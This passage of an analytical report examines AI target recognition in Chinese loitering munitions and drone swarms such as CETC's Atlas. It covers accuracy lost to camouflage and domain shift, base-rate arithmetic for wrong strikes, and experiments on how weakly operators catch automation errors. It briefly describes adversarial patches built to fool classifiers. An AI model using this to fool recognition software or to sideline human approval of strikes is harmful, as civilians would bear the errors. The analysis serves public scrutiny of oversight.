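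With all three cameras, the system finds 704 of every 1,000 camouflaged vehicles, compared with 616 for the best single camera, but it also raises about 79 false alarms instead of 56. A computer carried by the drone processes each set of images in only 16 milliseconds, which is fast enough. The weight, cost and size of three cameras might be a problem, especially for a small munition that destroys them on impact.

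These figures come from a test that used four fifths of one image collection for training and the rest for testing. Vehicles with camouflage unlike that in the training images could be harder to recognize. The figures also do not show how much camouflage reduces accuracy, because every vehicle in the collection is camouflaged. A better comparison would use the same types of vehicle with and without camouflage. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes such a test, with 303 web photographs of seven vehicle types under foliage, nets or special coatings and 190 of the same types uncovered. In that collection, the main difficulty is identifying a vehicle's type rather than finding it, because camouflage hides the details that distinguish one tracked vehicle with a turret from another.

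Some patterns are meant to deceive software rather than people. In *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology designed patches that made an image classifier assign targets to a wrong class they had chosen. They had built the classifier themselves, and an enemy's software would presumably be harder to fool without a copy to test patches on. Still, their work shows that Chinese weapon designers expect opponents to use recognition software too and are looking for its weaknesses.

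### New places

Woods and towns appear in both the training and the test images from Fuzhou, so the scores do not measure performance in a desert. To measure the effect of terrain alone, a team could leave one landscape out of the training images and test on it. The war images that Wu and colleagues used come closer to testing unfamiliar ground, but the tanks, cameras and light changed along with the landscape.

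The problem persists with thermal cameras. They depend less on daylight, but a road may be warmer than a truck at noon and colder at night. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports substantial differences within and between collections of infrared drone images, which vary in place, time of day, weather, flight height and sensor. Software trained on one collection may therefore do badly on another, even though both show cars from above in infrared.

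### How much accuracy the remedies recovered

Most proposed remedies either train the software on a wider range of images or make it less dependent on the look of a particular place or camera. Another approach, as in Fuzhou, is to add sensors. Huang and colleagues also consider combining visible and infrared images a key technique for aircraft.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
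| More sources of simulated images, best detector | War images, strict AP | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| More sources of simulated images, mean of four detectors | War images, strict AP | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| Detector redesigned for bad weather | Artificial weather, usual mAP | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Three cameras instead of the best single one | Camouflaged vehicles, usual mAP | 77.2% | 82.7% |

Only the first two rows measure recovery from a real domain shift. RT-DETR trained on the third simulated set scored 82.8% on simulated images and 37.4% on the war images, a loss of 45 points. Adding the other two sets to its training recovered five points, about a ninth of the loss. The average gain across detectors was smaller, and Cascade R-CNN performed worse with the added sets.

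Real pictures probably help more. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that adding even a small number of them to many simulated ones can substantially improve a detector, including one that recognises types of military vehicle. They consider it an open question why so few pictures make so much difference. A detector trained only on simulated images may learn to rely on flaws in the simulation, such as unnaturally clean textures, and a few photographs may be enough to correct this. Wu and colleagues did not try adding real pictures, so their study does not show how far 42% would have risen with, say, 100 photographs from Ukraine.

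Simulated images may also be more useful for initial training than as the only training data. For *AMOD*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2026) made 73,920 military images with Arma 3, the game also used to make the Chinese academy's second set. They found that detectors first trained on these images did well on real aerial image collections, even ones showing civilian objects.

The choice of detector also matters, but the evidence conflicts on which handles unfamiliar images best. RT-DETR was the most robust design in the Chinese study, whereas Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which DETR, an earlier transformer detector, did comparatively poorly on such images. In the Beijing weather test, where training and test images came from the same collection, the small standard RT-DETR scored two points below a YOLO11 model. RT-DETR's advantage on the war images may depend on how they differed from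 its training images, or on its pretraining.

Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that developers can fully close the gap, because they cannot foresee every condition the software will meet. In a war, the enemy also has a reason to change those conditions. Crews in Ukraine have welded cages and screens onto their tanks to stop drones, changing the outline that a detector looks for. Photographs taken early in a war would help retrain the software, but some would soon be out of date.

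## What an accuracy figure implies about the object struck

The chance that a munition hits the right object depends on the detector's accuracy, on how many other vehicles are in the search area, and on whether anyone checks the detections. A detector's test score would therefore not equal that chance even if the detector lost no accuracy to domain shift in a war. Yu makes a similar point about ATR in general, writing that a performance figure describes a whole system and is not simply a statistic of the data.

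### Rare targets

Suppose a hypothetical detector finds 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. In a test with 100 military trucks and 100 other vehicles, it would make 90 correct detections and 5 false ones, so about 95% of its detections would be right. In an area with 10 military trucks and 190 other vehicles, it would on average find 9 of the trucks and wrongly flag 9.5 of the other vehicles, so only about 49% of its detections would be right.

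| Vehicles in the area (assumed) | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military trucks, 100 others | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 military trucks, 190 others | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 1 military truck, 199 others | 0.9 | 9.95 | 8% |

The software is the same in all three rows. The odds that a detection is right are 18 (90/5) times the ratio of military trucks to other vehicles. With equal numbers of each, the odds are 18 to 1. With 19 other vehicles for every military truck, they are 18 to 19, slightly worse than even.

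If 2 of the 10 military trucks belong to the side that launched the munition, only about 7 of the 18.5 detections, or 39%, are enemy trucks. The published Chinese tests don't label civilian vehicles, so they provide no measured figure to replace the assumed 5%.

The next table, also with invented figures, shows the possible effect of raising the confidence threshold in the area with 10 military trucks and 190 other vehicles.

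| Threshold | Military trucks found | Others wrongly flagged | Military trucks missed | False detections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 1 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Medium | 70% | 1% | 3 | 1.9 | 79% |
| High | 50% | 0.2% | 5 | 0.4 | 93% |

An army that wants to stop a supply convoy may not accept missing half the vehicles, especially if a munition that finds nothing is lost anyway. A higher threshold also prevents mistaken strikes only if false targets score lower than real ones. If the software gives a certain model of farm truck a score of 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 will not prevent a strike on the truck and its driver.

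### How Chinese specialists evaluate recognition

Engineers at the National University of Defense Technology know many of these problems. *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023) describes several ways to measure performance. One uses the probabilities of detection and false alarm, which correspond to the 90% and 5% above and do not change with the mix of vehicles. Another uses precision and recall, which researchers tend to use for deep learning. Precision depends on the mix, though the review does not discuss this.

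He and colleagues also recommend the confusion matrix, a table showing how often the software mistakes each type of vehicle for each of the others. In their example with three types of armoured vehicle, the software recognises two 90% of the time and the third 70%. Adding rows for buses and tractors would show how often the software mistakes each for a military vehicle.

The review follows MSTAR, an American programme from the 1990s on recognising vehicles by radar, in treating test conditions as only a subset of the conditions a system will meet in use. The US Air Force's laboratory later separated standard conditions, which supply the training data, from extended ones, which vary the target, the ground or the sensor's angle. Testers keep the extended data secret from the developers. Most of the Chinese laboratory tests would count as standard, while the test on war images from Ukraine is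 closer to an extended one.

A recognition rate is also less certain when it comes from fewer test images. The review gives the usual 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* samples as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the imaginary detector wrongly flagged 5 of 100 other vehicles in its test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9.3%. In the area with 10 military trucks and 190 other vehicles, the share of its detections that are correct could then be as high as 87% or as low as 34%.

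He and colleagues also explain how a buyer can test whether software meets the recognition rate in its contract. The buyer assumes that it does unless the test gives strong evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the contract demands 90%, the test has 100 samples, and the buyer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing good software. Software that recognises only 84 of the 100 would still pass. With 1,000 samples, it would need to recognise 884. A small test therefore favours the seller, and an army more worried about wrong strikes could reverse the assumption and make the seller prove the rate.

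The review uses weights to account for how much different errors matter. An evaluator scores the software on each measure, multiplies each score by a weight reflecting the decision-maker's preferences, and adds up the results. The choice of weights can determine which detector scores higher. For example, an evaluator could score the low and medium thresholds above on the percentage of military trucks found and the percentage of other vehicles correctly left alone. With equal weights, the low threshold scores 92.5 and the medium one 84.5, although the low one produces five times as many false detections. The medium threshold scores higher only if the evaluator gives sparing other vehicles more than five times the weight of finding trucks.

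He and colleagues propose no particular weights and do not discuss civilians. Their method could account for a bus full of passengers only if someone decided in advance how much the passengers should count. They also argue that engineers cannot fundamentally resolve whether the software is safe to rely on as long as they test it as a "black box", and they hope that analysis of its inner workings will help.

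### What an operator's check could add

Suppose an operator must approve every nomination in the area with 10 military trucks and 190 other vehicles. The rejection rates below are assumptions.

| Operator | Military trucks struck | Other vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Rejects 80% of false nominations and 5% of true ones | 8.55 | 1.9 | 82% |
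| Rejects 30% of false nominations and 5% of true ones | 8.55 | 6.65 | 56% |
| Rejects half of all nominations, true or false | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |

A careful operator prevents most of the wrong strikes and loses little by doing so. An operator who catches only 30% of the false nominations still lets through nearly seven vehicles that are not military trucks. The last row shows an operator who distrusts the software but cannot tell its mistakes from its successes. Such an operator halves the number of wrong strikes but leaves the share of strikes that are right unchanged.

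Both the careful and the careless operator are "in the loop". To know which is more realistic, one has to look at experiments.

### How well people catch the software's mistakes

The results conflict, partly because the tasks differ. Some of the most worrying come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 people in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of eight pictures, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

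The participants had unlimited time, but the symbol had gone, so they could not check who was right. An operator with a clear live picture can look again, so the experiment is a better guide to cases where the video is blurred or has just cut out.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave participants 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, which could be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets changed an estimated 8.3% of their answers to match it, compared with 18.2% for the others.

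Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, though they did not test this directly and surveyed the two groups three years apart. They also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it probably overstates the groups' distrust of the AI.

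The cadets judged the aircraft themselves before the AI gave its answer, and some had already got it wrong, so the 8.3% does not mean that they would catch 91.7% of a munition's false nominations. An operator usually sees the software's box first. Having operators judge the vehicle before they see the software's label might protect them from its mistakes, but it would take more time.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both pictures were of the same person. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had the least time to look, but on average they were still less accurate than the system alone.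 When the system was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy at all three viewing times.

People who overrule the system can therefore introduce more errors than they remove. Their check can still be useful in war, because average accuracy counts all errors equally. An operator who wrongly spares one truck and saves one bus leaves the average unchanged, but most people would prefer that result to striking both. Each participant also saw only two system errors at each speed, which is a small sample for measuring how well an individual catches them.

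Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, people screened luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds and accepted many of the software's wrong recommendations. In the other, participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. But in *Split-Second Decisions*, military cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position. AI support made them more likely to follow obviously wrong advice, and a shorter time limit did not make this worse. Time may matter more when people have to recognise something in a picture than when they have to weigh facts they already have.

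Some soldiers are reluctant to trust such software. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion to the AI's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI, and that more detailed information removed the gap.

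This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they would notice when the computer has mistaken a tractor for a target, because the reported results concern willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to tell true nominations from false ones. An operator who is generally reluctant to approve strikes could produce results like those in the last row of the table above.

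These experiments suggest that a rejection rate of 80% is more plausible for a trained operator with a clear picture and some time, and 30% for one with a poor picture and very little time. None of them tested operators of loitering munitions, and they do not provide a rejection rate for the table.

### Three seconds per target

China's Atlas system is designed for swarms of up to 96 drones. If each drone nominated one object, and assuming a single operator had five minutes to review them all, the operator would have about three seconds for each. That is less than half the shortest time the cadets had for their aircraft. In those three seconds, the operator would have to find the box on the screen, look at it, decide and press a button.

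If 49% of the 96 nominations were correct, as in the example, about 47 would be military trucks and 49 would be something else. An operator who rejected 80% of the false ones would let through about 10 wrong strikes, while one who rejected 30% would let through about 35. Ten operators would have half a minute for each nomination, so crew size could matter as much as detector quality.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human intervention is the least reliable way to fix algorithmic errors. If so, an army would do better to prevent false nominations, for example by choosing a road that civilians do not use. But the operator may be the only person who sees a bus that has taken a wrong turn onto that road. Because a three-second check is weak, the army has as much reason to give operators more time as to rely on them less.

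### When every drone makes the same mistake

If all the drones in a swarm run the same software, trained on the same pictures, they may all mistake the same object for a truck. Several reports of a truck therefore don't necessarily confirm that it is one.

Suppose the swarm attacks only if a second drone agrees with the first. If the drones' errors were independent, the second would also flag 90% of the 9 military trucks and 5% of the 9.5 other vehicles, leaving 8.1 correct detections and about 0.5 false ones, so 94% would be right. If instead the second drone confirmed 95% of the correct detections and repeated 80% of the false ones, about 53% would be right, hardly better than with one drone. All these rates are assumptions, and published accuracy tests mostly score one detector on one picture at a time, so they do not show which case is closer to the truth.

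An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated on one type of object. A rate of 5% could mean that the software misidentifies any vehicle one time in 20, or that it always misidentifies one model of bus that makes up 5% of the traffic. In the second case, a swarm might attack every such bus it found. Human operators make mistakes too, but 20 people are less likely to misjudge the same bus in the same way.

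Viewing a target from several angles helps when the angle caused the mistake. A drone that sees only the front of a truck between two trees may mistake it for a military truck, while another drone can see the livestock in the back. Yu writes that a system in complex surroundings generally cannot recognize a target at first sight and has to observe it repeatedly or continuously, and that combining sources usually reduces uncertainty. Different sensors can also help when they make different mistakes, as the cameras' detectors did in the Fuzhou test.

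Viewing a target from more angles helps much less if the software was never trained to recognize livestock trucks. The drones also have to match their views to the same vehicle, which is hard in a convoy.

A swarm's false-alarm rate also depends on how its software combines the drones' reports. If five drones look at a bus, each has an independent 5% chance of flagging it as a target, and one detection is enough for an attack, the chance of a wrong strike rises to about 23%. Extra drones reduce false alarms only if the software requires them to agree, but it then misses more real targets.

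### Could better recognition reduce wrong strikes?

There is a strong theoretical case for better software. Suppose the hypothetical detector still finds 90% of military trucks but wrongly flags only 1% of other vehicles, instead of 5%. Without an operator, about 83% of its detections would be right, slightly more than the careful operator achieved with the old software. Adding that operator would raise the figure to about 96%. Shereshevsky accepts that military AI may help armies distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

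Software can also help people search. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, volunteers looked for a letter T among many Ls. Boxes drawn by simulated software helped them find it even when the boxes were right only half the time. The volunteers could check each box by looking carefully, but an operator may not have time to do that.

But correct labels do not always change what people do. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 Australian trainee officers, who watched short films of a person approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some films had correct on-screen labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

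The statistical model estimates that, in the clearer films, trainees decided correctly 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the person held an unusually shaped camera. The estimate for the rifle was 94% whether the label was right or wrong. The trainees apparently relied on what they saw rather than the label, even when what they saw misled them.

Only 27 of them saw the blurred films, in which labels should matter most, and the estimates for those films were so uncertain that a real effect was still possible. In one set of blurred films, the model's estimate for correct decisions about the rifle was 90% with a correct label and 70% with no label. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the assumption that better labels prevent wrong shots, but does not refute it. It also has little bearing on munitions that strike without approval, where better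 recognition changes the result directly.

Better software may also lead to more strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If an army made 100 strikes with 82% accuracy, it would hit 18 wrong objects. If better software raised accuracy to 95% but the army made 500 strikes, it would hit 25. Shereshevsky presents the concern about scale as theoretical and leaves open whether armies without such systems would destroy much less.

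Better recognition should reduce wrong strikes if the number of attacks stays about the same and the software gets better at identifying the vehicles actually in the area. A higher score on a collection of tank pictures is not evidence of either condition.

### Hitting the right object and choosing it

A perfect recogniser would find all 10 military trucks, flag none of the 190 other vehicles and identify which army owns each truck. Suppose an operator sent four munitions with orders to attack enemy trucks in the area, and each hit one. Every strike would be correct, but no person would have chosen which four of the 10 trucks to hit, even if the software selected one parked beside a clinic instead of one on the open road.

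A weapon can accurately hit an ambulance that an operator marked by mistake, so accuracy and human choice have to be measured separately.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces a line from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, through laser-guided bombs and bombs steered to coordinates, to automatic target recognition. Bombs became far more accurate, but a person still pointed the laser or entered the coordinates, so accuracy was easier to confuse with human choice of the target. With target recognition, accuracy can keep improving even when a person no longer chooses the object struck.

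Requiring approval keeps a person in the decision, but sometimes that person contributes very little. An operator who accepted all 96 nominations in five minutes would have approved every object without making the strikes any more accurate. People may also feel less responsible when AI contributes to a decision. In the experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decided whether to launch drone strikes and then rated how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. They averaged 75 when they decided alone and 69 with AI advice. The drop is small, but these participants made every decision themselves, even when AI advised them.

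Shereshevsky's work with the lawyer Yuval Shany suggests one reason why it might matter who chooses a target, even if every strike hits a lawful one. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A commander might let an ammunition truck drive on to find out where it unloads, or spare it because its crew seems about to surrender. A munition programmed to attack enemy trucks would hit it even if its recognition software worked perfectly.

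## Demonstrations and manufacturers' claims

On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed Atlas, a drone swarm system from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), picking out one of three similar-looking targets and hitting it. CETC engineers had called the operator a bottleneck in their 2025 review. Atlas went from reconnaissance to impact outdoors at least once, whereas the military recognition tests in the published literature used stored images or simulators.

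### Three targets on a test range

Atlas consists of the Swarm-2 launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. According to the English text accompanying CCTV+'s footage, *China's drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026), three visually similar targets stood in the strike zone, one representing an enemy command vehicle. The system scouted the area, "autonomously identified" the command vehicle and launched drones, which locked on in the air and hit the target.

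The 79-second film shows drones leaving the launcher, an operator at work and screens with a view of the range. A CETC engineer, Zhang Wei, then says, "Our drone swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle." Zhang announces an "autonomous strike" and invites viewers to watch through the camera of a drone that has locked on. The sequence ends with the impact.

CCTV's Chinese report, *首次全流程展示！国产无人机蜂群作战系统震撼亮相* (2026), gives the same order of events. It calls the three objects 靶标, a general word for practice targets, so they could have been real vehicles or mock-ups. It says they were similar in shape but not how they differed. The test would have been hard if the only difference was an extra antenna, but it could have been easy if one target had a different colour or a warm engine.

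A Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones and launches one every three seconds to keep them safely apart, so it takes about two minutes and 20 seconds to empty the launcher. CCTV says that one technician can control 96 drones, the load of two launchers. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) gives the figure as 96 drones per command vehicle, which is a weaker claim because a vehicle may have a crew of several people.

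The strike itself was much smaller. Zhang mentions one drone locking on, and the Chinese text describes the hit as a single blow. CCTV does not describe the drones dividing several targets among themselves in an attack, although that ability is one of the main reasons to build a swarm.

Not all 96 drones would necessarily be looking for targets. In a second Chinese text from CCTV, *大规模、全自主！我国无人机蜂群战力硬核盘点*, Zhang explains a display on which some drones close off an area, others search it or circle a target, and a third group waits to replace losses. The operator may therefore have fewer than 96 strikes to approve, and more time for each than the about three seconds allowed by a five-minute review of 96 nominations.

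### Who or what chose the command vehicle?

In one sense, people chose the target before the drones took off. The second Chinese text says that the swarm's main task was to strike the command vehicle. In FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, a rough transcript of an English-dubbed version of the programme, the presenter also announces this task at the start. The system then had to work out which of the three targets fitted the description.

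Only one object in the test fit the description, and the test team had put it there, so describing the target amounted to choosing that particular object. On a real road there might be two command vehicles, and the same order would leave the software to choose between them. If there were none, the order would send it after the wrong target.

CCTV does not say whether anyone approved the target after the system had found it. The operator may have marked it on a screen, accepted the software's nomination or only watched. Zhang's repeated use of "autonomous" fits the last possibility best, but Zhang also says "we will carry out" the strike, which could mean that the crew still had to give a command. Gramegna (2026) asserts in *China's Atlas System* that no human picked the target, a stronger claim than CCTV's own texts make.

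Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish demonstration in which the drone chose the target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. The detail about the map shows that a person limited the area and the software selected the object. The reports on Atlas identify what the swarm was ordered to hit, but not who gave the final approval.

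According to CCTV's texts, the system identified the command vehicle before the launcher opened. If so, something other than the drone that struck the vehicle must have seen it first, presumably reconnaissance drones already in the air. The attacking drone then had to find the same vehicle again from their report. There would also have been a pause before the launch in which a person could approve it.

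EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), which retells a report from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, places the launch before the identification of the target. In FindTube's transcript, the launch cover is also already open when Zhang announces that the swarm has found its target. If that order is right, the attacking drone could have recognised the vehicle itself. The film doesn't prove the order, because editors often rearrange shots.

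It is also unclear where the recognition software ran. CCTV says that the swarm-control algorithms give each drone a "smart brain", but the functions it lists are communicating, sharing information and keeping formation, none of which requires a drone to recognise a vehicle. If the view from the drone's camera was live, video was reaching the ground, and a computer in the command vehicle could have run the software. The speeds that Li and colleagues measured on small boards make onboard recognition plausible. CETC could have demonstrated it by cutting the video link before the system identified anything.

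### "Without human control"

Hosford quotes CETC's engineers as saying in a 2026 CCTV video that the drones can "operate entirely on their own without human controls" and can work together to finish the mission with "zero signal". These claims would be strong evidence that the operator is optional if they described the current version of Atlas.

FindTube's transcript has what seems to be the same passage, but as a statement of aims. The stated goal is for drones to understand their teammates' intentions without communication signals, and "ultimately" for drones in the air, on the ground and in the water to work together without human control. The transcript is a poor source, with garbled sentences and "robotic vault" where the speaker means a robotic wolf. Still, "the goal is" and "ultimately" are unlikely to be transcription errors, though a translator could have added them.

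Even if drones can already work together without human control, they do not necessarily choose what to strike. They can keep formation, divide up an area and fill in for lost drones by themselves while they wait for someone to approve a target. State television can therefore advertise an "autonomous strike" while the defence ministry insists on human control of weapons, as long as nobody specifies what the human controls.

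### How much one success proves

A system that picked one of the three targets at random would be right one time in three. If a viewer initially thought it equally likely that Atlas was guessing and that it always recognised the command vehicle, one success should raise the probability of the second explanation from 50% to 75%. The success is some evidence that Atlas can recognise the vehicle, but not much on which to judge a weapon.

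An army would want to know how often the system succeeds. If attempts are independent, it takes 29 successes in a row to support a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*, where *p* is the true success rate. At a rate of 90%, that chance is 5.2% for 28 attempts and 4.7% for 29, and it is lower for a less reliable system.

| Successes in a row, no failures | Success rate supported with 95% confidence | Chance of the same run by guessing among three |
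|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% | 33% |
| 3 | At least 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | At least 74% | 0.002% |
| 29 | At least 90% | Practically zero |
| 59 | At least 95% | Practically zero |

Three successes would make guessing an unlikely explanation but would be weak evidence of reliability. A team that planned for one failure would need many more attempts, with 45 successes in 46, to support the same 90% reliability.

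These calculations work only if the team counts every attempt, and CCTV does not say how many times the crew tried. A system that guessed would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and the broadcaster could then show only a success. There is no evidence that this happened with Atlas, but viewers of an edited film cannot rule it out.

Such a test is more likely to mislead for reasons other than guessing. If the software had the command vehicle's coordinates, or if its training images showed the same three targets on the same range, it could succeed every time and still fail elsewhere. Twenty-nine repetitions of that test would not reveal the problem. The testers would have to move the targets between attempts, replace the look-alikes, and use vehicles and ground the software had never seen.

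The demonstration put three targets in a strike zone with orders to hit one of them, so it didn't test whether the software would hold fire when the right target was absent. Software that always attacks the best match it sees will do well when the right target is present, but will attack something else when it isn't. Some attempts should therefore include no command vehicle.

The software is also more likely to choose the wrong vehicle when there are more look-alikes. Suppose it has a 5% chance of preferring any given look-alike to the real command vehicle, and that these mistakes are independent. It would then choose correctly about 90% of the time with two look-alikes, but only about 13% of the time with 40. A good result among three vehicles on a range is therefore weak evidence that the software would find the right one in a busy town.

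CETC probably knows much more about how well its target recognition works than it has published. A crew can test recognition without destroying a drone each time by flying past the targets repeatedly and recording which one the software selects. A company that intends to sell the system has good reason to run such tests.

The single successful demonstration shows that the vehicles, drones and software can complete the whole sequence under some conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so reliably. Army Recognition similarly argues that the film mattered because it showed the full process and not just the hardware. The hit itself, however, mainly demonstrates guidance.

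### Two hundred drones and one soldier

Two months earlier, on 20 January 2026, CCTV had reported on a larger swarm from the National University of Defense Technology, the military university behind the simulated strike studies. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, CCTV claimed that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, and that the system distributed tasks by algorithm and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) adds that the algorithm had been trained in simulators and real flights.

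CETC had already launched 200 fixed-wing drones at once, according to Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists Chinese flights with 67, 119 and 200 drones. The newer claims concern how few people the swarm needs and how it copes with jamming.

According to Tom's Hardware, an American technology site, CCTV said that the drones took off from several vehicles at the same time. The site identifies the launcher as Swarm-1, which also holds 48 drones, so a swarm of more than 200 would need at least five launchers. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that each drone carries an "intelligent algorithm" and that the drones cooperate by "autonomous negotiation". Here "intelligent" refers to coordination, and the published accounts of the broadcast mention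 no software that recognises targets.

DroneXL (2026) argues that "controlling" 200 drones from one screen means supervising them. The soldier sets objectives and watches the drones' status, while algorithms set flight paths, avoid collisions and divide up the tasks. The footage showed researchers monitoring several drones on one screen. If the automation failed in flight, no one could steer 200 drones by hand. DroneXL also says the test almost certainly took place in clear weather over mapped ground, which is a reasonable guess.

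An algorithm can assign targets to drones without weakening human control. If an operator approves ten trucks and the algorithm decides which drone attacks which truck, a person has still selected all ten. But if only six drones are left and the algorithm decides which four trucks to spare, the software is choosing targets from the operator's approved list. CCTV's phrase about switching to strike could describe either case.

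According to DroneXL, Xiang said that drones under interference could plan their own paths and carry out "swarm coverage searches", which means flying so that their cameras together cover the whole area. If jamming also blocks the video, nobody on the ground can see what the cameras find. The drones could store the pictures until the link returns, or bring them home, but to use the pictures immediately they would need to recognise targets on board. In the quoted remarks, Xiang does not say whether a drone that had lost contact could then switch from searching to striking.

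### CETC's account of its own technology

On 6 September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute, Zhang Wei's employer, published an assessment of how far Chinese swarms had come. Liang reports in Global Times that the institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress people, but that this is different from being effective in combat. It judged swarms on survival, awareness of their surroundings, planning, carrying out missions, and learning.

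The institute claimed that China has a mature awareness system in which several drones combine their observations. It said this allows "autonomous target screening", camouflage recognition and precise positioning, but that "deep awareness of small targets in high-clutter environments" still needs improvement.

The admitted weakness matches the laboratory results, in which Li and colleagues' detector had the most trouble with small targets. It matters most early in the search, when a swarm would decide which objects to inspect more closely. Viewing an area from several drones should help with objects that trees hide from one side, but it does not make a distant truck larger in any of the images.

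"Screening" could mean that the software discards obvious false detections before showing the rest to an operator, or that it ranks vehicles by importance and sends drones to attack the top ones. The Global Times account gives no accuracy figures and does not mention human approval.

The institute also said that swarms of identical drones can recover by themselves from losses, broken communications and electromagnetic interference, but that mixed groups of air, ground and sea vehicles still struggle where an enemy blocks their signals. Recovery seems to mean that the network re-forms and the mission continues. For a munition, that could mean either keeping its place in the search or attacking a truck without human approval.

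The institute said that swarms have progressed from fixed programs to software that improves through trial and error and practice against simulated opponents, but that "fully autonomous online evolution", or learning in flight, is still to come. If weapons now learn mainly before deployment, testers can at least examine the version of the software that will be used in flight.

CETC criticised the industry for duplicating projects and caring more about hype than results. Its proposed remedies included frequent demonstrations and realistic drills, but these demonstrations would help outsiders assess the technology only if CETC also published the failures. Admitting weaknesses makes a manufacturer more credible, though listing unsolved problems is also a good way to seek research funding.

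### What sellers mean by "intelligent"

In advertising for munitions, "intelligent" or "AI" can refer to recognising targets, tracking a target already selected, or navigating, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images when satellite signals fail. Only recognition enables the software to choose a target by type, but all three may use the same camera and computer.

| Product and seller | What the published claim covers | Operator's part in the strike |
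|---|---|---|
| CH-901 and FH-901, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) | Camera guidance for the CH-901; a film of an FH-901 hitting a tank | Not specified |
| FL60A, Norinco | Launch from a tube | Not specified |
| Long-range munition, Aerospace CH UAV | Missions alone or with other weapons | Not specified |
| Sunflower 200, COBTec | An "AI" seeker with thermal and visible cameras | Not specified |
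| V-4100 vision module, Xuzhou Shuotai | "Autonomous target recognition" | Not specified |

The CH-901, which dates from 2016, can circle for up to an hour, uses a camera to find its target and dives at up to 288 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it covers 400 metres in five seconds. Camera guidance could mean that an operator watches the video and marks a target, such as a truck, or that software finds the target by itself. A truck-mounted launcher with 48 tubes, which appeared in 2020, lets a crew send many CH-901s at once, but they do not have to coordinate with each other to be launched together.

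CASC has promoted the closely related FH-901 with a video in which one destroys a tank from above. Majumdar reports this in *China demonstrates new UAV capabilities* for the defence publisher Janes, which could not reach CASC to ask about the munition's features. Global Times calls the FH-901 the Chinese equivalent of the American Switchblade. Buyers can infer the weapon's rough size and type from that comparison, but not that it shares the Switchblade's software or rules for approval. Neither the video nor the comparison includes a claim about target recognition.

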